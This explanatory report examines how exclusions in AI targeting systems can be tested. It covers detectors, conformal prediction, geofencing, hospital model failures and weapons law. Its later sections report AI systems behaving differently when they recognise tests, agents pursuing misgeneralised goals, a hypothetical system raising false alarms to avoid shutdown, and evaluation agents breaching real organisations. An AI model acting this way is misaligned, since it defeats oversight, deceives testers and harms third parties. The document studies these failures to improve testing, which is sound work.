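| Study | Familiar objects | Unfamiliar objects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuellar and colleagues, infrared | Seven military types | Pickup, SUV, T-72 tank, ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun | 0.90 |
| Cuellar and colleagues, infrared | Five tracked types | Six wheeled types, including the pickup and SUV | 0.79 |
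| Cuellar and colleagues, infrared | The six wheeled types | The five tracked types | 0.87 |
| Lee and Kim, radar | Howitzer and four armoured vehicles | Bulldozer, two tanks, lorry, anti-aircraft gun | 0.91 |
| Lee and Kim, radar | The bulldozer, tanks, lorry and gun | The howitzer and armoured vehicles | 0.45 |
| Inkawhich, radar | Seven of ten vehicle types | The other three types | 0.84 |

The results depend heavily on which objects are treated as unknown. Lee and Kim used the same kind of detector and similar amounts of training data in both rows, but swapping the known and unknown vehicles made a fairly good detector slightly worse than guessing. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known vehicles, it let through 32% of the unknown ones before the swap and 94% after. Their improved version raised the AUROC after the swap to only 0.63. In their most favourable experiment, with all the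 training images, that version let through 12% of the unknown vehicles. A supplier who honestly reports only the better split may still mislead the buyer.

The infrared result most relevant to an exclusion is probably the 0.79 for wheeled vehicles, since a system that looks for tracked vehicles should reject cars. But four of the six wheeled types were military, and Cuellar and colleagues don't report them separately from the other two. Their curves show the trade-off between thresholds, but they don't recommend a threshold or give an error rate for one. Neither they nor Lee and Kim included an ambulance or a person among the unknowns.

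Detectors do best on inputs that no one would mistake for a target. Inkawhich got an AUROC of 0.96 for handwritten digits and more than 0.99 for random noise, but 0.84 for unfamiliar military vehicles. Before the extra training on ship pictures, the AUROC for noise was 0.21, so the classifier usually assigned higher confidence to noise than to real vehicles of the types it was trained on. The extra training fixed this, but it raised the AUROC for unfamiliar vehicles by only about 0.02.

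Detectors can also mistake familiar vehicles for unfamiliar ones when conditions change. Inkawhich found that the scores of unfamiliar vehicles overlapped so much with those of familiar vehicles seen from a steeper angle that no threshold could separate the two groups well. A threshold strict enough to stop the unfamiliar vehicles also rejected most of the familiar ones. For the same reason, a single score for unfamiliarity doesn't reliably distinguish a snow-covered truck from a truck with a red cross.

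A detector of unfamiliar inputs can flag many images that a classifier identifies correctly. In the Navy and Air Force study of fifty radar classifiers, Rainey and colleagues measured each picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the training data and set the threshold to reject 1% of familiar pictures. For the four classifiers they examined closely, the detector flagged every photograph of a small object and every noise image. But it also flagged 48 to 92% of clean simulated vehicle images, which the classifiers identified with 91 to 99% accuracy, and 16 to 32% of real images from the familiar angle. These results give reason to doubt the claim in Warner and Patel's *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data* (2024) that a detector for satellite pictures of ships lets an operator know whether to believe the classifier.

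Copy A, the weakest of the four, misclassified 417 of those 1,345 real images. The published percentages imply that the detector would have withheld 194 of these errors, along with 212 correct answers, and let the other 223 errors through. On the steep images, copy D had the most images flagged and the highest accuracy. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is a poor proxy for whether a model can perform its task. The detector still provided some information, since on real images from the familiar angle all four copies had a higher error rate for flagged images than for accepted ones (48% against 24% for copy A).

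### What gets through, and what happens to the rest

Suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and catches 80% of unfamiliar ones, and a drone meets 1,000 familiar and 50 unfamiliar objects.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 familiar objects | 950 | 50 |
| 50 unfamiliar objects | 10 | 40 |

Ten unfamiliar objects get past the detector, and the classifier has to give each of them one of its labels. If five of them are civilian vehicles and it labels them "military truck", the weapon wrongfully selects all five despite the detector. At the rates Lee and Kim measured for the Mahalanobis detector, about 16 of the 50 would get through with the first set of vehicles and 47 with the swapped set.

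A drone usually sees an object more than once. Suppose one accepted frame is enough for an attack, and the detector accepts an unfamiliar object 20% of the time in each frame. If errors are independent, the chance that it accepts the object in at least one of five frames is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Errors in successive frames aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, though still at least 20%. Requiring the detector to accept all five frames would let far fewer unfamiliar objects through, but if it rejects 5% of familiar objects in each frame, it would reject 23% of them over five frames, again assuming independence.

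Makers must also decide what a system does when it abstains. An autonomous weapon can fly on, return or destroy itself somewhere harmless, but it needs enough fuel and a safe place to do so. A decision-support system can pass the case to a person. In this example, the person would get 90 rejected objects, 50 of them familiar, and might soon start approving them without checking. It would be worse if the software treated a lack of response as permission.

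Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would support only some exclusions. It could stop the system from selecting a kind of vehicle absent from the training data, but not a rescue worker whose records resemble those of people labelled as militants in training, because those records are familiar. A lawful target that surrenders may also look familiar until the last few seconds. The detector would tend to reject the enemy's newest tank as well as an unfamiliar ambulance, because both differ from the training data.

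### When such detection can be learned at all

Better detectors will help, but only up to a theoretical limit. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues asked whether a method that trains only on familiar examples can approach, as the number of examples grows, the lowest error that any rule in the chosen family can reach on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

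They proved that this requires a condition. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, then for every α

lowest error on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

In other words, a single rule must be able to do as well as possible on both kinds at once. No rule can do this when the two kinds overlap. Suppose a military truck and an unfamiliar civilian lorry look the same on camera when they are under netting. The detector does best on trucks by accepting the picture and best on unfamiliar lorries by rejecting it. The better choice for the mixture depends on how common such lorries are, and the detector can't learn that from pictures of trucks.

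Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, if the unfamiliar inputs could be almost anything and the rules have limited complexity. In other cases detection is learnable, for instance when there are finitely many possible inputs, the two kinds don't overlap and the family of rules is rich enough. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but so large that this result offers little practical assurance.

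The theorems rule out a general guarantee for a detector that has to handle every possible unfamiliar input, though detectors may still be useful without one. A developer who can limit what may appear, as over open sea or in the path of a ship's missile defence, has a better case for relying on one than a developer who sends a drone into a town.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee with very little mathematics, and it works with any recogniser, however large. A developer collects pictures of 99 different ambulances that were not used in training, records the "truck" score of each, and sets the attack threshold so that a score must exceed all 99. If nothing distinguishes the next ambulance from these, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new one exceeds the threshold is at most 1 in 100.

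More generally, the method produces a set of possible labels, such as "truck or ambulance", and guarantees that

P(the correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate that the developer has chosen. To get this, the developer measures how poorly the correct label fits each of n calibration pictures, sorts these n values and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Every label that fits a new picture at least that well goes into the set. A weapon could then hold its fire whenever the set contains a protected class. If the recogniser is poor, the sets will be large and the weapon will rarely fire, but the guarantee will hold.

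The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. This assumption fails if the calibration cases are 99 ambulances photographed in summer and the new one is in snow, or if they are 99 frames of the same ambulance and the new frame shows a different one. Opponents who change what the camera sees break the assumption on purpose. Statisticians can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to calibration cases that will be more common in use, but they need examples of those cases and must know how much more common they will be.

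The guarantee is also an average. Suppose developers calibrate for 95% coverage and 5% of ambulances are under netting. The sets could include "ambulance" for 99% of the ambulances without netting and only 19% of those with it, and overall coverage would still be 95%. Developers can calibrate separately for netted ambulances if they have thought of netting and have pictures of ambulances under it.

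An unlucky set of calibration pictures can also give a poor threshold. With 99 ambulances, there is about a 5% chance that the threshold lets through more than 3% of future ones, which is in line with the limit from an error-free test of the same size. A guarantee of 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999 different ambulances, so the method doesn't save the work of collecting them.

Some verifiers use conformal prediction where exact proofs are infeasible. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool NNV has this option, which scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The method suits exclusions for classes of object that developers can name and photograph in the conditions of use. It gives no guarantee for kinds of object absent from the calibration examples, and if an analyst has labelled a civilian as a fighter, the guarantee applies to the wrong label.

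### Looking inside the network

Engineers can also examine the features a network computes before it gives an answer. In a method called probing, they collect the network's internal numbers for pictures with and without a red cross and fit a simple rule that tells the two groups apart. If the rule works on new pictures, the internal numbers contain information about the cross. To test whether the network uses that information, engineers can remove the corresponding pattern from the numbers and see whether the truck score rises.

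Such an experiment could reveal that an exclusion for ambulances depends almost entirely on the red cross. Developers would then know to test unmarked vans. This is useful because a failure rate alone doesn't explain the failures. But finding one feature that matters doesn't show that there are no others, and nobody has a complete description of what a large network computes.

Pictures that highlight the "important" pixels call for particular caution. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned numbers in image classifiers with random ones and found that some popular methods still highlighted much the same pixels. A reassuring picture of a tank with its turret highlighted may therefore reflect the tank's outline more than how the network classified it. Rainey and colleagues also looked for a geometric property of a classifier's internal features that would predict where it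 works, but have not yet found one.

For now, inspection is a way to find faults and choose better tests. It does not by itself establish any exclusion.

### Fixed limits on place and time

The strongest guarantees are for exclusions that don't require the system to recognise anything. Engineers can specify "never strike outside this area" and "never strike after 14:00" exactly, because these rules depend only on coordinates and a clock. A short conventional program can check every attack the learned recogniser proposes against them. Engineers then have to verify only that program and its connection to the weapon's trigger, not the recogniser's millions of learned parameters.

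The result is conditional. Suppose the program permits an attack only if the estimated position lies at least a distance b inside the permitted area. Engineers can then prove that the weapon never strikes outside the area provided that

position error + distance travelled after the last check + radius of the explosion ≤ b

With an error of 40 metres, 30 metres of travel and a blast radius of 30 metres, b must be at least 100 metres.

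The proof depends on a correct bound on the position error, which navigation engineers have to establish separately. When jamming cuts off satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position from its own motion, but the error grows. If the error starts at 10 metres and grows by at most half a metre per second, it can reach 40 metres after one minute. The program can count the seconds and disarm the weapon at that point. False satellite signals are more dangerous, because the drone may calculate a wrong position while estimating that its error is small. If the drone finds its position by matching camera pictures to a map, the proof may again depend on a learned component.

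An expiry time remains dependable when a map boundary does not, because an ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a few seconds a day and a drone can read it without radio contact. An expiry time also limits how far the drone can stray.

These limits can protect a listed hospital, a town or everyone outside a stretch of front line, but not an ambulance that drives into the permitted area. Being inside that area also doesn't make someone a lawful target. The limits have to cover the whole flight. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia reportedly hit an apartment building on its way to another point, so even a mathematically proven check on the aim point alone would not have kept it away from that building.

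## Systems that behave differently in tests and in use

A targeting system can stay within its exclusions throughout testing and violate them in use. The setting or people's behaviour may have changed. The system may have learned a goal that coincided with the intended one only in testing, or its behaviour may depend on signs that a test is under way. Not every kind of system can fail in all these ways. A fixed detector, like the recognisers in Maven, turns an image into scores and stays the same after training. A trained agent chooses actions, such as where to fly and when to strike, and has learned to do so by trial and error, usually in simulation. A general-purpose model answers written requests, and it also becomes an agent when other software carries out the actions it writes.

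### Criteria written for another setting

On 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of a Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, and that the crew fired in self-defence.

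People had programmed the Patriot's computer with criteria for classifying missiles by flight profile and other characteristics, so its classification rule was not learned. The criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent towards its base. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A broad target profile may do little harm where only missiles fly towards the battery, but here friendly aircraft were coming in to land.

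The system was meant to exclude friendly aircraft through identification friend or foe, in which a ground station sends a radio signal and equipment on the aircraft replies. The Tornado's encrypted reply never came, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked the equipment before engine start and found it working. The battery could also have requested an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

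The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had included little about false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, so the criteria were not the only cause. But investigators could read the criteria and judge them too broad for Kuwait. With a learned detector, they would have had only a list of categories and millions of numbers to examine.

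### A hospital model at other hospitals

Hospitals provide better measurements of how a learned system performs after its release, because doctors usually find out later which patients were ill. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells medical-records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

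Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on patients at the University of Michigan. The model separated patients with sepsis from the rest with an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

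Epic's sepsis model performed worse in the University of Michigan's test than in Epic's own, partly because the two tests measured different things. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores from after the clinician had acted. Singh adds that Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that it uses a definition that matters less to patients. A test on Epic's own labels could not have revealed this labelling problem.

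The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so these orders could improve the model's accuracy even though it was supposed to predict infections before doctors suspected them. A decision-support system could likewise gain accuracy from an analyst's earlier suspicion if its data included signs of it, such as an order to monitor someone's phone.

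A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of the setting more cleanly because it used one clinical definition of sepsis everywhere. It followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUROC of Epic's original model ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across these systems. Epic had meanwhile released a second version, which each health system tuned on its own past patients.

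| Health system | AUROC, second version | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Separate tuning can change what a given score means, which may explain some of the difference in thresholds. But an army that adjusts a recogniser for each front would face the same difficulty, because a threshold that excludes ambulances on one front may not exclude them on another.

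Outside tests don't always give worse results than the developer's own. Epic's figures for the second version were 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and three of the four health systems in the study matched or beat that range. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the original version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. So a buyer can't correct a developer's figure by subtracting a standard amount. A bad result also doesn't necessarily end a system's use. More than 100 organisations still used the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

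Any learned system can perform worse when its setting changes. A fixed detector has to process new images, a trained agent also has to handle new terrain, and a general-purpose model also has to handle requests that nobody tried in testing.

### People who adapt to the system

Sepsis patients don't try to change their scores. People near a weapon may do so as soon as they learn what it responds to.

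A story from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) shows how little effort this can take. Paul Scharre tells it in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it with comments from him. DARPA was developing a robot to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they played a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected.

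Business Insider adds that the robot stood in the centre of a traffic circle. Two Marines somersaulted towards it for 300 metres, two more approached under a cardboard box, and another Marine held up fir branches. The robot detected none of the eight Marines. It had learned from people walking, and a box hides a person's legs, arms and gait.

The story comes from a DARPA official's recollection, and none of these accounts includes the robot's detection rate for people who walked up to it without such tactics. The sample is also small. Applied to zero successes in eight independent attempts, the formula for tests without failures would show only that the robot detected fewer than about 31% of such approaches, and the attempts by Marines who moved in pairs were not independent. Scharre warns that the result doesn't represent what AI could do by 2023. The robot still failed in a familiar way,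 on an input outside its training distribution, but here people chose the input because it was outside.

The Marines wanted to avoid detection, and a guard robot that misses an intruder has failed to find its target. If a weapon relies on the same kind of detector for a "never a person" exclusion, a miss removes the person's protection, because the weapon doesn't recognise them as someone to spare. Civilians may cause such misses unintentionally, since someone crawling through rubble or carrying a mattress doesn't look like a person walking.

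Opponents can exploit agents and general-purpose models too. With a general-purpose model, even the user can do it, as Vals AI's video-game description showed.

### A goal that only coincided with the intended one

Some agents recognise everything they need to and move skilfully, but still do the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, developers give an agent a reward, a number that measures success, and adjust the agent so that actions leading to high rewards become more likely. This process reinforces any goal that earns the reward in training, including goals the developers did not intend.

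*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to finish these levels reliably. When the team put the coin in random places within reach, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

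"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from a loss of skill with a formal condition. Let τ be the path that the agent takes in the changed setting. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the reward there is low and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

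The left side is the probability of such a path if something is pursuing one of many possible goals, and the right side is its probability if a mechanism is acting without a goal. A drone that spins into the ground in unfamiliar terrain has lost its skill, while one that flies around the air defences and hits a bus has kept its skill but used it on the wrong object.

A test score can make a system seem to pursue its intended target when it is reaching that target by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it by accident in some levels. A weapon's test report could be just as misleading if the intended targets often stood where the weapon was going anyway.

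Other experiments in the same study used mazes. One agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, and the team then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape, although nothing in its training had determined which of the two mattered.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could later find coins anywhere in the level. In both cases, though, the researchers knew that the coin's position was the problem.

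For an agent trained in simulation to attack, an exclusion could fail in the same way. Suppose the developers give it 10 points for each missile launcher it destroys and take away 100 for each civilian it hits. In every simulated landscape, the civilians are in villages and the launchers are in woods, so an agent that avoids civilians and an agent that avoids villages would earn the same score. After 10,000 simulated missions without a civilian casualty, the developers might report a failure rate below 0.03% per mission. If shelling then empties a real village and its inhabitants camp in the woods beside a launcher, nothing an agent learned about avoiding villages would stop it from firing.

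The developers could put civilians in the woods in some of the simulations, and the CoinRun results suggest that a small share might be enough, but the developers would have to think of doing this. The simulated civilians might also all be on foot, unarmed or active only by day, and the agent could learn any of these patterns instead of the intended rule.

An agent that keeps learning after release could correct some of these errors. In *CoinRun*, one such agent kept learning in the changed levels, without any reward, and went back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck. A weapon that kept learning would have a target profile that changes in the field, which Moyes wanted to prohibit.

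In June 2023 newspapers wrongly reported that an AI drone in a US Air Force simulation had "killed" its operator, who could veto its strikes. War on the Rocks' *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* recounts how Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, then explained that he had described a thought experiment and that nobody had run the simulation. In the thought experiment, the drone got points for destroying air defences and pursued exactly those points, so the fault lay in the reward its developers had written, not in goal misgeneralisation.

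War on the Rocks argues that weapons tests exist to find such behaviour and that developers should respond by fixing it. This is sensible, but it works only if a test triggers the behaviour. The CoinRun agent behaved faultlessly in the original levels, and only a test with the coin in a new place showed that it had learned the wrong goal.

A fixed detector takes no actions, so it has no goal to get wrong, though it can learn shortcuts, which arise in a similar way. General-purpose models can learn the wrong goal because developers also train them with rewards. These models can earn reward by working out what the graders want.

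### Responses to signs of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious. The ability matters because a test result predicts behaviour in use only if the model would behave the same way without signs that it was being tested.

The simplest measurement is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it is probably being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported such counts for an experimental training run used in making OpenAI's model o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya and published by OpenAI, includes a later analysis of the same run. In tests of whether the model would misbehave, the share of samples in which it mentioned being in such a test rose from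 2% to 20.6%, while in tests of ability alone the share stayed at zero. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training, so nobody had trained the model on tests for misbehavior.

A broader category of reasoning also grew in both kinds of test. It covers any reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario, whether or not the model identifies the task as a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that such reasoning helps to get high rewards on many tasks, in which case more training could produce more of it. The model did not generally behave better as this reasoning increased, and in many of the tests for misbehaviour, the rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed about as high as before. Such reasoning was rare in use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

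Counting mentions probably underestimates how often a model uses a clue, since it can use one without writing about it. After later training, reasoning about oversight in one scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down the reasoning.

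Researchers can also ask models directly, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did in *EvalDetectBench*. They gave twelve models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked where each came from. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that in an earlier study, from 2025, the best model was still below a simple human baseline. These scores depend on details of the method, such as which model produced the real conversations, which accounted for about 11% of the variation in the answers. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, because a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to do so on its own.

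For a third kind of evidence, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied probes to the internal activations of six models. In every model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test, though the model may not use it.

### How much a recognised test distorts the result

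Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and wrongfully selects protected objects at a rate of q₁ in those tests. In the other tests, and in use, its rate is q. The testers will measure

r × q₁ + (1 − r) × q

If q is 10% and the model selects nothing protected when it recognises a test, then recognising 20.6% of its tests lowers the measured rate to 7.9%. That error is small compared with the effect of snow on Maven. But if the model recognises 90% of its tests, the testers will measure 1%, a tenth of the true rate.

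Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a test than in use, because actions in a simulation have no consequences. Several models in the Vals AI study marked far more targets once the researchers called the task a game. A model that recognizes a targeting test could therefore look more dangerous than it would be in use.

Researchers disagree about whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour much. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that it affected how often o3 misbehaved. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites work that treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities that vary independently. The o3 finding and Knecht and colleagues'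 finding can both be true of different models and tasks. There is better evidence that models can recognise tests than that they regularly behave differently as a result.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Developers have started to compare how often models mention being tested during tests and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives similar rates for most of the developer's safety tests and for ordinary use of Beam, a language model, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

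More realistic tests would help, but their realism may be limited. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, observes that many serious risks arise only in tasks that models probably don't yet do in real use, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. For example, a request to a commercial model to choose targets from drone video is more likely to come from a researcher than from an army, though the opposite would be true for a version installed in a military command post.

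### Tests that reached real organisations

The people running a test can also be wrong about its boundaries. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anadolu Agency reported the disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

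Earlier that month, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. It judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

The evaluators meant to measure what the agents could do inside a closed environment, but the environment wasn't closed. Military staff could make the same mistake with a decision-support system. If they try it out in an exercise while it is connected to a live target database, a practice target could remain in the database afterward. A later reviewer would see an ordinary entry, as the reviewers of the school in Minab did.

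These incidents involved general-purpose models that could run commands on computers. A fixed detector only produces scores, so it can't break out of a test, but the software that receives those scores may be connected to something the testers have forgotten about.

### How far the evidence applies to weapons

The hospital evidence strongly supports the inference that weapons will also lose accuracy in changed settings. Epic's model and a vehicle recogniser both apply a rule fitted to past examples, and both lose accuracy when new cases differ from those examples in ways that affect how well the rule works. The Air Force's missile recogniser and Maven provide direct military evidence. The hospital results can't be used to predict the size of the loss in weapons, so an AUROC of 0.63 for sepsis gives no estimate of how many ambulances a drone will select in a new country.

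The experiments on goal misgeneralisation are clear and other researchers have repeated them, but they used small games. Whether the results apply to a particular weapon depends on which parts of it were trained. If only the recogniser was trained, and ordinary programs choose the route and the moment of attack, there is no learned goal to misgeneralise. If a single network learned the whole task from rewards in simulation, CoinRun is a close parallel. Colijn and Podar describe a hypothetical surveillance drone that should track enemy movements but starts tracking aid convoys. Their other scenarios are also hypothetical.

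The case for evaluation awareness in weapons is much weaker. Colijn and Podar also imagine a surveillance system that identifies enemy positions correctly in tests but later raises false alarms in use so that nobody shuts it down for poor performance. A simple image classifier has no known way to develop this behaviour. It has no memory of earlier images and no representation of its own future, and it gives the same image the same score on a test range or a battlefield. It may still do better on the test range because the vehicles there resemble its training images, but this does not require it to recognise a test. Engineers could check that the scores depend only on the images by running recorded battlefield images through the same detector, which should return the scores it gave in combat.

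Unlike an ordinary detector, a general-purpose model in a decision-support system gives answers that depend on the whole conversation, including anything that suggests a test. Such a model could also affect an ordinary detector trained on its labels, if it treated the footage as a game or a test and marked people it would otherwise leave out.

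## What this requires of weapons testing and legal review

Before an army uses a new weapon, engineers normally run developmental tests to check whether it meets its specification, for instance whether a recogniser finds the listed vehicles at the required range. Soldiers run operational tests in conditions meant to resemble combat, lawyers judge whether the law allows the weapon, and senior officials decide whether to field it. Because the lawyers and officials rarely measure anything themselves, they won't know how many ambulances the system selected if the testers counted only the tanks it found.

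### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". A few weapons are unlawful in all circumstances. For example, Article 51 prohibits the use of any weapon that can't be directed at a specific military objective. Most weapons are lawful in some places and unlawful in others, so a review's value depends largely on how precisely it describes the permitted use.

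The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol limits the review to the normal use that the state expects at the time of the review. Normal use of a rifle needs little explanation, but a learned recogniser's error rate can change with the season, the angle of view and the local vehicles. If the reviewers don't specify these conditions, a commander can't tell which uses they approved.

Article 36 sets no tests, standard of evidence or duty to publish. It also binds only parties to the Protocol. The United States and Türkiye are not parties, though the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. Ukraine's delegate pointed out at the September 2026 talks in Geneva that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript).

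Decision-support systems may not be reviewed at all. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats autonomous weapons as weapons in the legal sense because they apply force themselves, and distinguishes them from software that only informs a person's decision. An army could therefore review a drone but not the tool that drew up its target list, even if both contained the same recogniser. Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on the law on cyber weapons for criteria to help states decide which AI tools deserve scrutiny. This is better than deciding by whether the software is attached to a warhead, since a wrong entry on a target list can lead to as many deaths as a wrong selection by a drone.

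### American and British test rules

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued the current edition on 25 January 2023, and Sari, who cites UN documents from June 2026, still quotes it. The directive requires developers to verify the hardware and software and then test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. They must show that the weapon completes its attacks within the area and time the commander intends, and that if it can't, it breaks off or asks the operator for input. They must also minimise the probability of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", which means force against people or objects the commander did not intend to target.

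This is close to a requirement about wrongful selection, but the directive sets no maximum rate and doesn't specify how many ambulances testers must show the system or in what weather. One programme's tests might support an upper limit of one wrongful selection in 30 encounters and another's a limit of one in 3,000, and both programmes could call their tests realistic.

Senior officials must approve most lethal autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised weapons, such as those that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The hypothetical anti-armour drone discussed below would need both approvals or a waiver.

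Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It covers all military AI, from office software to weapons, and makes a named senior officer in each defence organisation responsible for how that organisation uses AI. Project teams have to verify and validate a system throughout its life, including after release. Military lawyers carry out the Article 36 review separately. A rule this general can require evidence proportionate to the risk, but each team still has to decide how much evidence an exclusion needs.

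Both countries' rules depend on having enough people to apply them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to shrink to 46 people, about half its earlier size. Staff at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises American forces on how to avoid harming civilians, reportedly fell from about 40 to 9 during 2025. The center's specialists know how civilians move in a war, what they drive and where they shelter. They don't test recognisers themselves, but testers need that knowledge to choose realistic cases, and commanders need it if an approval depends on civilians being absent. The cuts make it less likely that someone outside a weapon's programme will ask what its tests left out, though they don't show that any particular weapon skipped a test.

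### A weapon that may attack armoured vehicles

A hypothetical drone may attack armoured vehicles but must not attack ambulances or people. It has a camera, a heat sensor, a learned recogniser for armoured vehicles, and a second recogniser that cancels an attack when it detects an ambulance or a person. A short conventional program blocks attacks outside a set area or after a set time. It also rejects any object less than four metres long, calculating length from the drone's height and the object's size in the picture. An operator can watch the video and abort an attack while the radio link works.

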